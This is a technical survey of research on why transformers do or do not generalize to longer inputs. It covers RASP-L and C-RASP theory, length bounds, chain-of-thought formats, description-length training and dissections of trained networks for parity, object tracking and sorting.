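In 2021, Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Some operations change each entry separately, as the feed-forward network does. Another combines, at each position, the values from earlier positions that meet a condition, as attention does. RASP has no loops or branches, and each line compiles into at most one layer.

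Transformers can represent some RASP programs that are hard for them to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore restricted the language to a learnable version, RASP-L. Its ordinary values are small integers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues reason that position signals that support halving on 20 tokens are unlikely to work on 50.

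Their conjecture concerns transformers that training has brought close to perfect accuracy in-distribution. Such a network is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- **Realizability:** a single transformer can produce the correct next token at every input length.
- **Simplicity:** RASP-L can express that computation.
- **Diversity:** no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but gives wrong answers elsewhere.

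The conjecture is based on a simple model of training, in which a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its data. If that program is correct at every length, the network will be too.

Counting is their main example. The prompt has a start marker, two numbers and the symbol ">", and the network must count from the first number to the second and then write an end marker. After "2 5 >" it should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and the end marker. This procedure gives the next token:

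1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it, *a* and *b*.
2. Read the latest token, *x*. If it is ">", write *a*. If it equals *b*, write the end marker.
3. Otherwise, write *x* + 1.

The procedure does not depend on how long the count is. Transformers trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 100. But when all the training counts had the same length, the networks did not generalize at all. A rule that stops after a fixed number of tokens also fits such data, so the diversity condition fails.

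### Testing the conjecture

Zhou and colleagues tried to write short RASP-L programs for seven tasks, succeeded for four, and trained transformers on all seven with 20 seeds each.

| Task | Short program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count | yes | almost perfect at 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median accuracy of 50% at 60 after training up to only 10 |
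| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | yes | perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort | yes | strong at 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | none found | failed |
| Add, in the usual format | none found | no better than chance at 5 tokens beyond training |
| Parity | none found | no better than chance at 5 tokens beyond training |

A program can sort a list with a single line that writes the smallest number in the list larger than the one just written. Copying a string without repeats needs only the lookup that Jelassi and colleagues described, using one symbol at a time. With a two-symbol alphabet, the lookup is ambiguous, so the program would have to track exact positions. Addition poses the same difficulty when the program has to find matching digits, and parity needs a running state that a program without loops cannot update bit by bit.

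Seven tasks are modest support for the conjecture, especially since researchers already knew when the language was designed that addition and parity were hard. The conjecture also predicted what would happen when Zhou and colleagues changed a task, which is stronger support. For parity, they labelled each bit with a letter and had the network write out the letters of the ones, with a running sign between them. The string 00110, labelled a to e, gives "+ c − d +", where the last plus sign means "even". A short program can produce this text, and after training on strings of up to 40 bits, every run was perfect on strings of 50 bits. The parity scratchpad of Anil and colleagues had failed because their models could not find the right bit to read, a problem the letters solve.

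A scratchpad can also make an easy task hard. A short program can find the most frequent symbol, but writing out the intermediate steps that Zhou and colleagues tried takes a longer one. Adding those steps made final answers less accurate and slowed training.

Zhou and colleagues tested the diversity condition on addition with the digits in normal order, where networks had failed on sums that carry through every digit. A correct program for this format exists, but it is long, and random sums contain so few long carry chains that a shorter, wrong program can fit them. The researchers changed only the training sums, to make short and long carry chains equally common. The networks then added longer numbers correctly, even when the carry ran through every digit.

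The conjecture predicts how trained networks behave, and Zhou and colleagues leave the mechanism to later work. They do not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled RASP-L program. They made one behavioural check, in which they fed the counting networks random numbers in place of a proper count. The networks almost always wrote the latest number plus one, as the procedure requires. Their usual mistake was to write the end marker too early, so they had learned to increment more reliably than to stop.

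The conjecture is also hard to apply to a new task. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, so nobody can check the diversity condition in advance. And failing to find a program for a task doesn't prove that none exists.

### Simple for which machine?

Other researchers have measured simplicity independently of the architecture. Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. Any function of bits can be written as a polynomial, and its degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term.

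Zhou and colleagues built a task for which the two accounts make different predictions. The task was to say whether all of 20 bits are ones. Half of the training inputs were all ones, and the rest had a single zero among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always ones. The formula *x*₁ + … + *x*₁₅ − 14 fits this data, since it gives 1 for the string of ones and 0 when one of the first 15 bits is zero. It has degree 1 and ignores the last five bits, so it gives the wrong answer when the only zero is among them.

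The shortest RASP-L program instead checks the whole input for a zero, because ignoring the last five positions would take extra code. The trained transformer behaved like this program and scored 100% on test inputs whose only zero was among the last five bits. Zhou and colleagues report that networks without attention do not generalize this way. They also say that their example does not refute the minimum-degree account, which was never claimed to cover every setting.

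Whether an algorithm is simple therefore depends on the architecture that runs it. Parity needs only two states in a recurrent network, which helps explain why recurrent networks learn it easily and transformers do not. Simpler solutions also do not always generalize better to longer inputs. In the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues, the more complex of two learned solutions extrapolates better.

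### C-RASP and a guarantee in the limit

RASP-L was never fully formal, so nobody could prove that a task lies outside it. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues replaced it with an extended form of C-RASP, a language whose programs can count, at each position, how many positions so far meet a condition. The programs can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not".

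Counting is enough for the bracket task. A program counts the opening and closing brackets so far, marks each position where the closing brackets are ahead, and counts the marks. On the string)( it produces these values:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
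| Marks so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program accepts a string if the two bracket counts are equal at the end and there are no marks. This string has equal counts but one mark, so the program rejects it.

C-RASP programs may also use a position signal that repeats with a fixed period and refer to tokens a fixed distance back. The repeating signal lets a program tell whether a string of identical symbols has even length. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can compute parity, which requires telling whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones.

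Their main theorem concerns an idealized training procedure. For each length *n*, the learner takes the transformers that can read up to *n* tokens and keeps those that are correct on every input of length up to *n*/2. From these it picks one that almost minimizes a penalty on the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention that depends on the distance between tokens. If C-RASP can express the task, then once *n* is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*, twice the maximum training length.

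The proof works by elimination. The penalty stays bounded as *n* grows, so the learner can choose from only finitely many distinct algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input of finite length, and once training includes all of those inputs, only correct algorithms remain. Training on short inputs can never distinguish a true parity rule from a table of counts if the table may grow with the data, but a cap on complexity eventually rules the table out.

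Real training falls well short of this ideal. It uses only a sample of the inputs and may not fit them exactly, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the lowest penalty. Ordinary training also does not include the penalty on distant attention, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep it small in wide networks.

They also explain why transformers of the kind in the theorem cannot do some tasks on arbitrarily long inputs. Suppose Alice sees the first half of an input and Bob the second half, each with *N* symbols. If such a transformer processes the input, Alice can send Bob everything his half of the computation needs in a message whose length grows only with log *N*, because attention uses the first half mainly through totals. But checking whether two arbitrary 1,000-bit strings are identical requires a message of about 1,000 bits,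 so for long enough strings Alice's message is too short. The same reasoning rules out copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, training on lengths up to 50 and measuring generalization at 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. Transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. One of the four failed tasks was to say whether the last symbol other than *e* in a string is *b*. A recurrent network only has to remember one symbol to do this, but the order of the symbols cannot be determined from counts alone.

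This is the best predictive record of any theory of length generalization in transformers so far, though Huang and colleagues chose their training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100. All of the tasks they tested are in TC⁰, so membership in that class alone would not have predicted which ones fail.

### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but does not specify that length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first numerical bounds for transformers of this kind. Their argument replaces a long input with a short one on which the network behaves in nearly the same way. For example, if the answer depends only on the proportions of zeros and ones, a string with 600 zeros and 400 ones has the same answer as one with six zeros and four ones. If a trained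 network and the correct one both work from proportions and agree on every short string, they must nearly agree on long strings.

Short strings can match only some proportions exactly. For a mix of 501 zeros and 499 ones, the nearest match among short strings is half and half. The training strings must therefore be longer if the answer changes quickly with the proportions or has to be very accurate. For one-layer transformers, Izzo and colleagues prove that a sufficient length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

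2^(*p*/γ)  and  *L*²Δ⁷*S*⁶τ²/ε².

Here *p* is the precision in bits and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. *L* measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position signal, *S* is the alphabet size, τ is how far back the network can use exact distances, and ε is the permitted error. In the second expression, halving the permitted error multiplies the length by 4, and doubling the alphabet size multiplies it by 64. These are worst-case guarantees, so a much shorter length may be enough for a particular task. For two-layer transformers, the bound grows exponentially with some of the weights in the first layer.

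Experiments by Izzo and colleagues support the general pattern. As test strings grew, the error levelled off. The level was lower when the training strings were longer, and higher when the target function changed more quickly or the position pattern had a longer period. They also point out that no bound is possible without some regularity in the data. If certain symbols appear only in strings above some length, a network cannot learn how to handle them from shorter strings.

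For any limit on program size, there are finitely many C-RASP programs, so some input length is enough to tell every pair of different programs apart. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, by Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, proves that no algorithm can calculate that length from the size limit, even for programs with two layers of counting. The length needed grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no formula for it can cover deeper transformers and all of C-RASP.

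The proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as *x*·*y* = *z*. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any system of such equations into a two-layer program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the system, so the program accepts nothing if there is no solution. If someone could calculate the length by which this program must differ from one that always rejects, if it ever does, they could check all strings up to that length and find out whether the equations have a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no general method can determine whether such equations have a solution, so no general method can calculate the length either.

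This result rules out a general method, but it does not show that any particular task is hard. Deciding whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s needs only one layer of counting, and Chen and colleagues had already proved in 2025 that training on moderately short strings is enough for one-layer programs. Yang and colleagues also prove that, for transformers that compute everything at a fixed precision, as real hardware does, training strings of length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and in the worst case necessary. But fixed-precision transformers can do less. For example, they cannot decide, for strings of every length, which of two symbols is more common.

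*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn) examines how many training strings are needed and how long they must be. It shows that a fixed-precision transformer without position encodings acts like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Any disagreement between the trained network and the correct one must therefore appear within a limited number of state changes. A training string can reveal the disagreement only if it is long enough to go through those changes.

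Length matters a great deal in one of their tasks, which is to decide whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. A random 15-letter string has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing them all, while a random 75-letter string has about a 92% chance. Even a very large set of 15-letter strings would therefore give the network few positive examples, while a small set of 75-letter strings would give it plenty.

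Henry and colleagues trained transformers in the ordinary way on three families of such tasks and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. When the training strings were longer, the transformers often needed far fewer of them. More complex target functions needed more and longer strings, but the size of the trained network made little difference. Their theory explains part of this by modelling training as drawing weights at random until a setting fits the data. In a large network, many more weight settings implement a simple function than a complex one, so random draws tend to find simple functions. The constants in the theory's bounds are still too large for the bounds to be useful in choosing a training length.

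### Chain of thought

Transformers that write out intermediate steps can in principle simulate any Turing machine, and so solve problems far outside TC⁰. Kraus and colleagues ask whether a transformer can learn to do this from short examples and still be correct on longer ones. They prove that if the network has a fixed set of symbols, no chain of thought that C-RASP can express solves a decision problem outside TC⁰. For problems outside TC⁰, the guarantee of Huang and colleagues therefore does not apply, and length generalization must fail for some ways of increasing the test length.

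To simulate a Turing machine, the network has to find the right cell of the tape, which is as hard as copying an arbitrary string. It must also find the latest of several values written for that cell, and it can't tell from counts which value came last. Hou and colleagues avoided the first difficulty in their Turing Programs by excluding repeated runs of symbols, but this limits which computations the method can handle.

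Kraus and colleagues remove both obstacles by changing what the network writes. Each cell gets its own label, called a signpost, and the network records changes in the cell's value. Suppose the entries for one cell are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1". The cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now contains 1. Counting the entries is enough, whatever their order. They prove that a transformer with a supply of signposts that grows with the problem can learn to simulate any Turing machine and extend the simulation to longer runs, again under idealized training. The number of written steps grows in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

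The signposts explain why index hints help with addition, and why a fixed list of hints runs out on long enough inputs. But a real model has a limited context, so a finite list can cover every input the model can read.

With a suitable format, parity doesn't require signposts. For the string 1101, the network writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are ones, and the last word is the answer. At each step, it only has to compare two counts. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on lengths up to 30. This format worked at up to twice the training length, while an ordinary running-parity format failed. On the task with five rearranged objects, performance stayed good up to about 1.7 times the training length with signposts, and further when the network also recorded changes. These results come from the best three runs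 of each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so they don't show how often training finds a solution that works on longer inputs.

### When the training loss favours the wrong solution

The idealized learners above favor simple solutions among those that fit their data perfectly. Ordinary training mainly minimizes a loss, and the exact rule does not always have the lowest loss. The earlier result from El-Naggar's group for simple recurrent networks is an example.

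In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) built the preference for simplicity into the objective. They searched for the network that minimizes the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the training data with its predictions. The second number is the standard loss. Gradient descent can't minimize the first, so they used an evolutionary search that varies the network's structure and keeps the best candidates. Their networks learned *aⁿbⁿ*, *aⁿbⁿcⁿ*, addition and other tasks, and the researchers could often prove that a network was correct on every input.

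The two objectives can favor different networks. Suppose strings of the form *aⁿbⁿ* come from a random process that stops adding *a*'s with probability 0.3 at each step, and 36 strings in a sample of 100 stop at the first step. A network that predicts 0.36 there has a lower training loss than one that predicts the true value of 0.3, but it saves only about 1.2 bits over the whole sample. If a special rule for the first step takes more than 1.2 bits to write down, adding it makes the combined objective worse. Every such adjustment improves the standard loss, but an exact counter with one constant stopping probability cannot make any of them.

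Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs on *aⁿbⁿ* in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024). According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks failed to learn the correct rule, although suitable weights existed, and the two usual penalties on large weights did not help. Among the objectives Lan and colleagues compared, only description length had the correct solution as a minimum. The 2025 paper also reports that networks starting from perfect weights move away from them when trained with the usual penalties or with none.

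In the bracket and counting languages in this work, the next symbol is often unpredictable. The answer to a sum, however, is fixed, so a network that adds exactly can bring its loss arbitrarily close to the minimum. When the answer is fixed, the loss does not penalize the exact rule, and the problem is that many wrong rules fit the short inputs equally well.

A better objective helps only if the search can find its minimum. In their later benchmark, Lan and colleagues trained a network on only 100 strings of the form *aⁿbⁿ*, with *n* up to about 20. It used a single hidden unit as a counter and made no mistakes up to *n* = 35,000, where they stopped testing. The same method failed on *aⁿbⁿcⁿ*, which the 2021 networks had learned with a wider choice of building blocks. Earlier work had shown that people can sometimes build networks by hand that score better on the objective than those the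 evolutionary search finds.

### Attention that spreads out as inputs grow

Even if training selects the right procedure, the network can fail to execute it because softmax dilutes attention as the input gets longer. Suppose the correct item's attention score is exactly 5 points above each competitor's. Softmax then gives it *e*⁵, or about 148, times the weight of each competitor. Its share of the attention is 148/168, or 88%, with 20 competitors, but 148/348, or 43%, with 200.

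| Competitors | Share with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 43% | 7.3 |
| 2,000 | 7% | 9.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.7% | 11.9 |

The correct item ranks first in every row, but whether the network answers correctly depends on how later layers use the weaker signal. If the correct item carries the value 1, the others carry 0, and a later layer treats values above 0.5 as "found", the network answers correctly with up to 148 competitors and fails with 149. A test on short inputs would not reveal this limit.

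For a token to keep the same share of attention, its score's lead over the other tokens must grow by about 2.3 each time the number of other tokens increases tenfold. Huang and colleagues build this into their theory by multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, and Zhou and colleagues allow infinitely large weights. Standard transformers have neither feature, so a network can satisfy the conditions of either theory and still lose accuracy on long inputs.

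Izzo and colleagues prove that without such scaling, the influence of a fixed number of nearby tokens shrinks to zero as the input grows, if the weights are bounded and the arithmetic is exact. They therefore multiply only the scores for nearby positions by the logarithm of the position. A nearby token with a position score of φ then has a weight at position *i* proportional to *i*^φ, while the other tokens together have a weight proportional to *i*. As the input grows, the other tokens dominate if φ is below 1, the nearby token dominates if φ is above 1, and both continue to matter if φ is exactly 1.

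Spreading attention over more tokens does less harm to tasks that depend on proportions, because these tasks need an average over many tokens anyway. They are limited instead by numerical precision. In a string with 501 ones and 500 zeros, the two proportions differ by only about 0.001, and the difference shrinks further in longer strings if the margin stays at one. At some length, a network that stores each number in a fixed number of bits rounds the difference to zero.

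## What dissection of trained networks shows

The theories above predict, from the task and the training data, whether a transformer will handle longer inputs, but they don't explain what the trained weights compute. To find out, other researchers have switched off parts of trained networks, overwritten their internal states and translated their weights into readable code.

### Composing steps in a tree

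A finite automaton updates its state once per symbol, so a recurrent network that imitates it takes 100 steps to read 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues asked how a transformer with only a few layers could produce the same states. They treated each symbol as a rule that sends every possible state to a next state. Two consecutive rules combine into one, and it doesn't matter which neighbouring rules the network combines first. It can therefore combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on.

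For parity, the rule for a 1 is "flip" and the rule for a 0 is "stay". The string 01101000 then takes three layers:

| Layer | Rules |
|---|---|
| Input | stay, flip, flip, stay, flip, stay, stay, stay |
| 1 | flip, flip, flip, stay |
| 2 | stay, flip |
| 3 | flip |

The count of ones starts at zero, which is even, so a final "flip" means "odd". Layer 2 computes the effect of the second half of the string without using the state in which the first half ends. Each layer doubles the number of symbols that one rule covers, so 100 symbols take seven layers and 1,000 take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for every finite automaton, with a width that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input.

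Many automata need fewer layers than that, and parity needs only one. Attention averages all the bits, which gives the share of ones and hence their number, and the feed-forward network converts that number to odd or even. Kozachinskiy and Steifer proved that parity needs two layers when a single network has to work at every length. Liu and colleagues instead construct a new network for each length, and its feed-forward part grows with the length because it must store an answer for every possible count.

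Another example is a robot that moves left or right along a corridor unless a wall blocks it. Once the robot has touched a wall, its position depends only on which wall it touched last and its moves since then. Two transformer layers can find that last contact and add up the later moves, however long the corridor is. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on this task, they found attention heads that picked out the latest contacts with the left and right walls, as in their two-layer construction.

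These examples belong to a large family. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that automata can be broken down into simple parts. If the only parts are counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that a symbol can reset, the number of layers a transformer needs depends on the number of states, not on the length of the input. Tracking the order of five objects can't be broken down into only these parts, so it probably requires the tree.

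### Exact on paper, brittle after training

Each of these constructions is exact at the length it was built for. To see what training produces, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one that tracks five objects, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. Memorization can't explain this, since the networks were trained on at most a million sequences, and even a two-symbol alphabet allows 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length. More complex automata needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued.

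A transformer that computes parity by counting ones learns the answers only for counts that occur in training, and a training set of random strings leaves out many counts. About one in 60,000 random 100-bit strings has more than 70 ones, and about one in seven billion has more than 80. A million training strings would include roughly 16 with more than 70 ones and almost certainly none with more than 80. This fits the errors on unusual counts that Liu and colleagues observed.

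Liu and colleagues removed the weakness by training the transformer to write out the running state after each symbol and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. It then matched the perfect accuracy of LSTMs on longer strings. The bias towards recent tokens helps it find the next bit to read, which the models of Anil and colleagues couldn't do. However, the network is slower because it again takes one step per symbol.

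The evidence that these networks count ones comes mostly from their errors. Liu and colleagues managed to interpret the internals of only a few simple networks, and they don't claim that the others match their constructions.

### Two mechanisms for tracking an order

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal computation much more closely. In their task, the model receives a row of objects and a list of rearrangements, and has to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120. They fine-tuned language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements, mostly using the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available model.

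One of their tests was activation patching, which overwrites part of a network's internal state during a run. They ran a model on one sequence and then on a copy with a different first rearrangement. During the second run, they replaced the internal states for the first few positions, at one layer, with those from the first run. If the model then gave the first run's answer, the later layers were still using those positions. If its answer didn't change, the information had already moved further along the sequence. They also trained probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular quantity, such as the current order, from the internal states.

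A step-by-step algorithm, a fully parallel one and a tree-structured one would each leave a different pattern in these tests. Li and colleagues found no sign of the step-by-step algorithm or the fully parallel one. A fully parallel solution with a fixed number of layers does exist for three objects, so training evidently doesn't always find the shallowest solution available.

The models instead fell into two groups. One used the tree, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. The other first computed whether the current order was odd or even. A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, like exchanging two objects, and even if it takes an even number, like moving the first of three objects to the end, which takes two. The current order is odd if the number of odd rearrangements so far is odd, and even otherwise. This leaves three of the six possible orders, and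 these models then used a tree to choose among the three. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm.

Several kinds of evidence separate the two groups. The attention scores in the table come from models trained on three objects. Each score is the share of sequence lengths at which a head attended significantly more to odd rearrangements than to even ones.

| | Tree | Parity first, then tree |
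|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | parity and full order together | parity over all 100 steps, then full order |
| Highest attention score for odd rearrangements | 3% | 90% |
| Where parity can be read | in the last layer or not at all | from early layers onwards |
| Where accuracy falls below 98% | same length for parity and full order | full order fails at a shorter length |

Models with the tree mechanism generally handled longer sequences than the other group, but in both groups accuracy held only up to roughly the training length and then dropped steeply. Depth was not the limit, because the 12 layers of this Pythia model could combine 4,096 rearrangements in an ideal tree.

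The last row of the table also shows that models with the parity-first mechanism still correctly identified whether the order was odd or even at lengths where they got the order itself wrong. The choice among the remaining orders therefore failed before the count did. Li and colleagues suspect that the models made this choice with a fragile, partly memorized procedure.

A small experiment shows more clearly how far each mechanism generalizes. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 rearrangements, then 25, 50 and 100. After the second stage, all five were perfect at 25. The two that had learned the tree mechanism could already handle 50, but the three that had learned the parity-first mechanism could not.

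Presenting the same data in a different order could change which mechanism a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while Pythia models tended to learn the tree if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-first mechanism if they hadn't. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by training models on another task first. Models first trained to predict only whether the result was odd or even then learned the parity-first mechanism, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have tended to learn the tree. Models that started from random weights always learned the tree if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents where certain rearrangements tended to occur together. Documents of purely random rearrangements had no such effect.

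Li and colleagues note that the signs they test for are necessary but not sufficient for each mechanism. The network's actual computation could match a tree on every test and still differ from it in detail.

### Two ways to sort

The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues differed much more in how long a list they could sort. These transformers had two layers, one attention head per layer and no position encoding, and they learned to sort lists of 16 different numbers from 1 to 256. Each network trained on the same lists, about 250 million of them, in the same order. Only the starting weights differed between runs.

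When Gatmiry and colleagues disabled the second attention layer, some networks still sorted lists of 16 perfectly, others got almost no lists right, and almost none fell in between. They call the first kind single-stage and the second kind two-stage. On longer lists, up to all 256 numbers at once, the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect and the single-stage networks failed.

After writing a number, the network has to find the next larger one in the list. In a single-stage network, attention gives most of its weight to that number but spreads some over slightly larger ones. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention. Gatmiry and colleagues think that the later parts of the network then pick the right number out of this blend. That is harder in longer lists, where the candidates are closer together.

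If a list contains *K* different numbers from 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). The share of gaps that equal exactly one is *K*/*N* on average. For numbers up to 256, this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

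Isolated pairs of consecutive numbers, such as 87 and 88, appear about once per training list, but long runs never appear. The chance that a random list of 16 numbers consists of 16 consecutive numbers is about 2 in 10²³. Single-stage networks fail on such crowded lists, while two-stage networks sort them correctly.

### How the second layer helps

In two-stage networks, the first attention layer can handle the smallest gaps between numbers by itself, and the second is needed for larger gaps. In most of these networks, disabling the second layer did no harm when the next number was exactly one higher, but it ruined their sorting of random lists.

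Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this in 23 two-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers up to 512. They forced each attention layer to attend to a number they chose and checked whether the network then output that number. Redirecting the second layer changed the output almost every time, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first layer, along the path that bypasses the second, sometimes worked at a gap of one but almost never at a gap of 20.

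At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to narrow the search for the second. If the current number is 250 and the experimenters force the first layer to attend to 280, the second layer usually attends to a number between the two, so it only has to compare a few values instead of ranking the whole list. In networks at ordinary gaps, the second layer focused on the correct number about 99.5% of the time, and the first layer about 86%. Gatmiry and colleagues offer this narrowing as a hypothesis about why two-stage networks extrapolate. Their interventions support the hypothesis but do not establish how much the narrowing contributes.

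The length of the training lists matters too. With 32 numbers per training list, single-stage networks got 89% of the positions right on a fully consecutive list, which means three or four errors. With 64, they made no errors. But every network failed abruptly once a gap between numbers exceeded some size, and that limit was lower with longer training lists, which contain fewer large gaps. The limit was usually higher for two-stage networks than for single-stage ones.

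Training lists can also be too short for the two-stage solution to work well. Every two-stage network trained on lists of at least 16 numbers sorted all 256 numbers essentially perfectly, but with shorter lists the results varied and no network was perfect. Knowing that a network uses both layers is therefore not enough to predict how far it will extrapolate.

### Steering the solution through the starting weights

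Gatmiry and colleagues could choose before training which solution the networks would learn by making the random starting weights of one layer slightly larger. They used lists of 16 numbers up to 128 and trained 100 networks in each condition. The scale in the table is the typical size of the starting weights.

| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
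| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Their explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights develops first because it receives larger updates. If the first layer learns to sort before the second is involved, the error is already low, so training puts little pressure on the network to use the second. Most of the steered networks extrapolated as expected for their type. A few networks whose second layer started with overly large weights did worse, apparently because they relied on that layer too heavily and lost the division of labour between the two.

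The difficulty of the task also affected whether networks were single-stage or two-stage. Nearly all were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, every network with 32-dimensional internal states was two-stage, and none with 80-dimensional states was. Networks seem to learn to use the second layer when it would be hard to tell neighbouring numbers apart with only one.

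The failure of single-stage networks depends on their having only one attention head. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, networks that used only the first layer sorted long lists correctly, and so did networks that had only one layer. With four layers and one head per layer, networks that needed only their first layer again failed on longer lists, while those that needed two or more again succeeded. The failure therefore comes from what a single head learns from sparse lists.

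### The reverse pattern for minimum-finding

Networks don't always extrapolate better when they use more of their layers. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by training the same two-layer design to find the smallest number in a list. The training lists had 16 numbers up to 4,096, this time with repeats allowed. Again, some networks used the second layer and others didn't, but here the networks that didn't use it did better on longer lists.

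Two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, while single-stage networks made more mistakes on lists with duplicates. Among 16 random numbers up to 4,096, neighbouring values are about 240 apart on average, but among 256 numbers they are only about 16 apart. Longer lists therefore have more numbers close to the minimum, which leads two-stage networks to make mistakes.

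Duplicates cause trouble by diluting attention. The attention weights on all copies of the second-smallest number add up, so the minimum needs a larger lead in score when there are more copies. A second layer may help with such fine distinctions, but Gatmiry and colleagues haven't studied these networks in as much detail as the sorting ones.

A third task was to make change greedily. The network receives a set of coin values and a target, and must repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 4 and 9 and a target of 14, it should write the remainders 5, 1 and 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to handle larger sets of coins better, but the link was weaker, and the networks formed a continuous range instead of two clear groups.

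Across these tasks, neither the simpler nor the more complex solution consistently extrapolated better. Extrapolation depended on whether the inputs that a solution handled badly became more common as length increased. A tester who knows which inputs those are can try them at the training length, as with the consecutive numbers, without building longer inputs.

### Translating trained networks into programs

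Several of the researchers behind the C-RASP theory have since tried to extract whole algorithms from trained weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a transformer as a program and then delete its unnecessary parts.

The first step creates a separate variable for each route information can take through the layers. Most of these variables have one entry per symbol or per position, so a person can read them, unlike a transformer's usual internal states. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization, which rescales the internal states by an amount that depends on the input. But a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

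The second step removes lines from the program, provided its answers still match the network's, including the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues require a match on at least 90% of random test inputs, and an input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every output position. They then try to replace the learned tables of numbers with standard operations, such as "find the position with the same symbol". For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the program shrank from 16 million lines to three. Attention counts how often each symbol occurs, and the network outputs the one with the highest count.

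The extracted program for copying a string without repeated symbols first labels each position with the symbol before it. It then looks for the position whose label matches the symbol just written, and copies the symbol there. Jelassi and colleagues had proposed this lookup, and here automatic extraction recovered it from the weights. The sorting program gives the most attention to the smallest number above the current one, and a second operation keeps only the strongest candidate. If no larger number remains, attention spreads evenly, which causes the network to write the end marker.

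For brackets nested at most four deep, the program gives equal attention to every symbol so far, including the start marker. After "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share equals that of a single bracket. The opening share minus the closing share is 1/4, equal to one bracket, so the depth is one. The program allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, and allows the string to end if the depth is zero.

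### How often decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On each of eight algorithmic tasks, at least one network extrapolated, and they could decompile it. They couldn't decompile the networks that failed on parity, addition and copying strings with repeats. The networks also extrapolated on 14 of 17 formal languages. Decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three.

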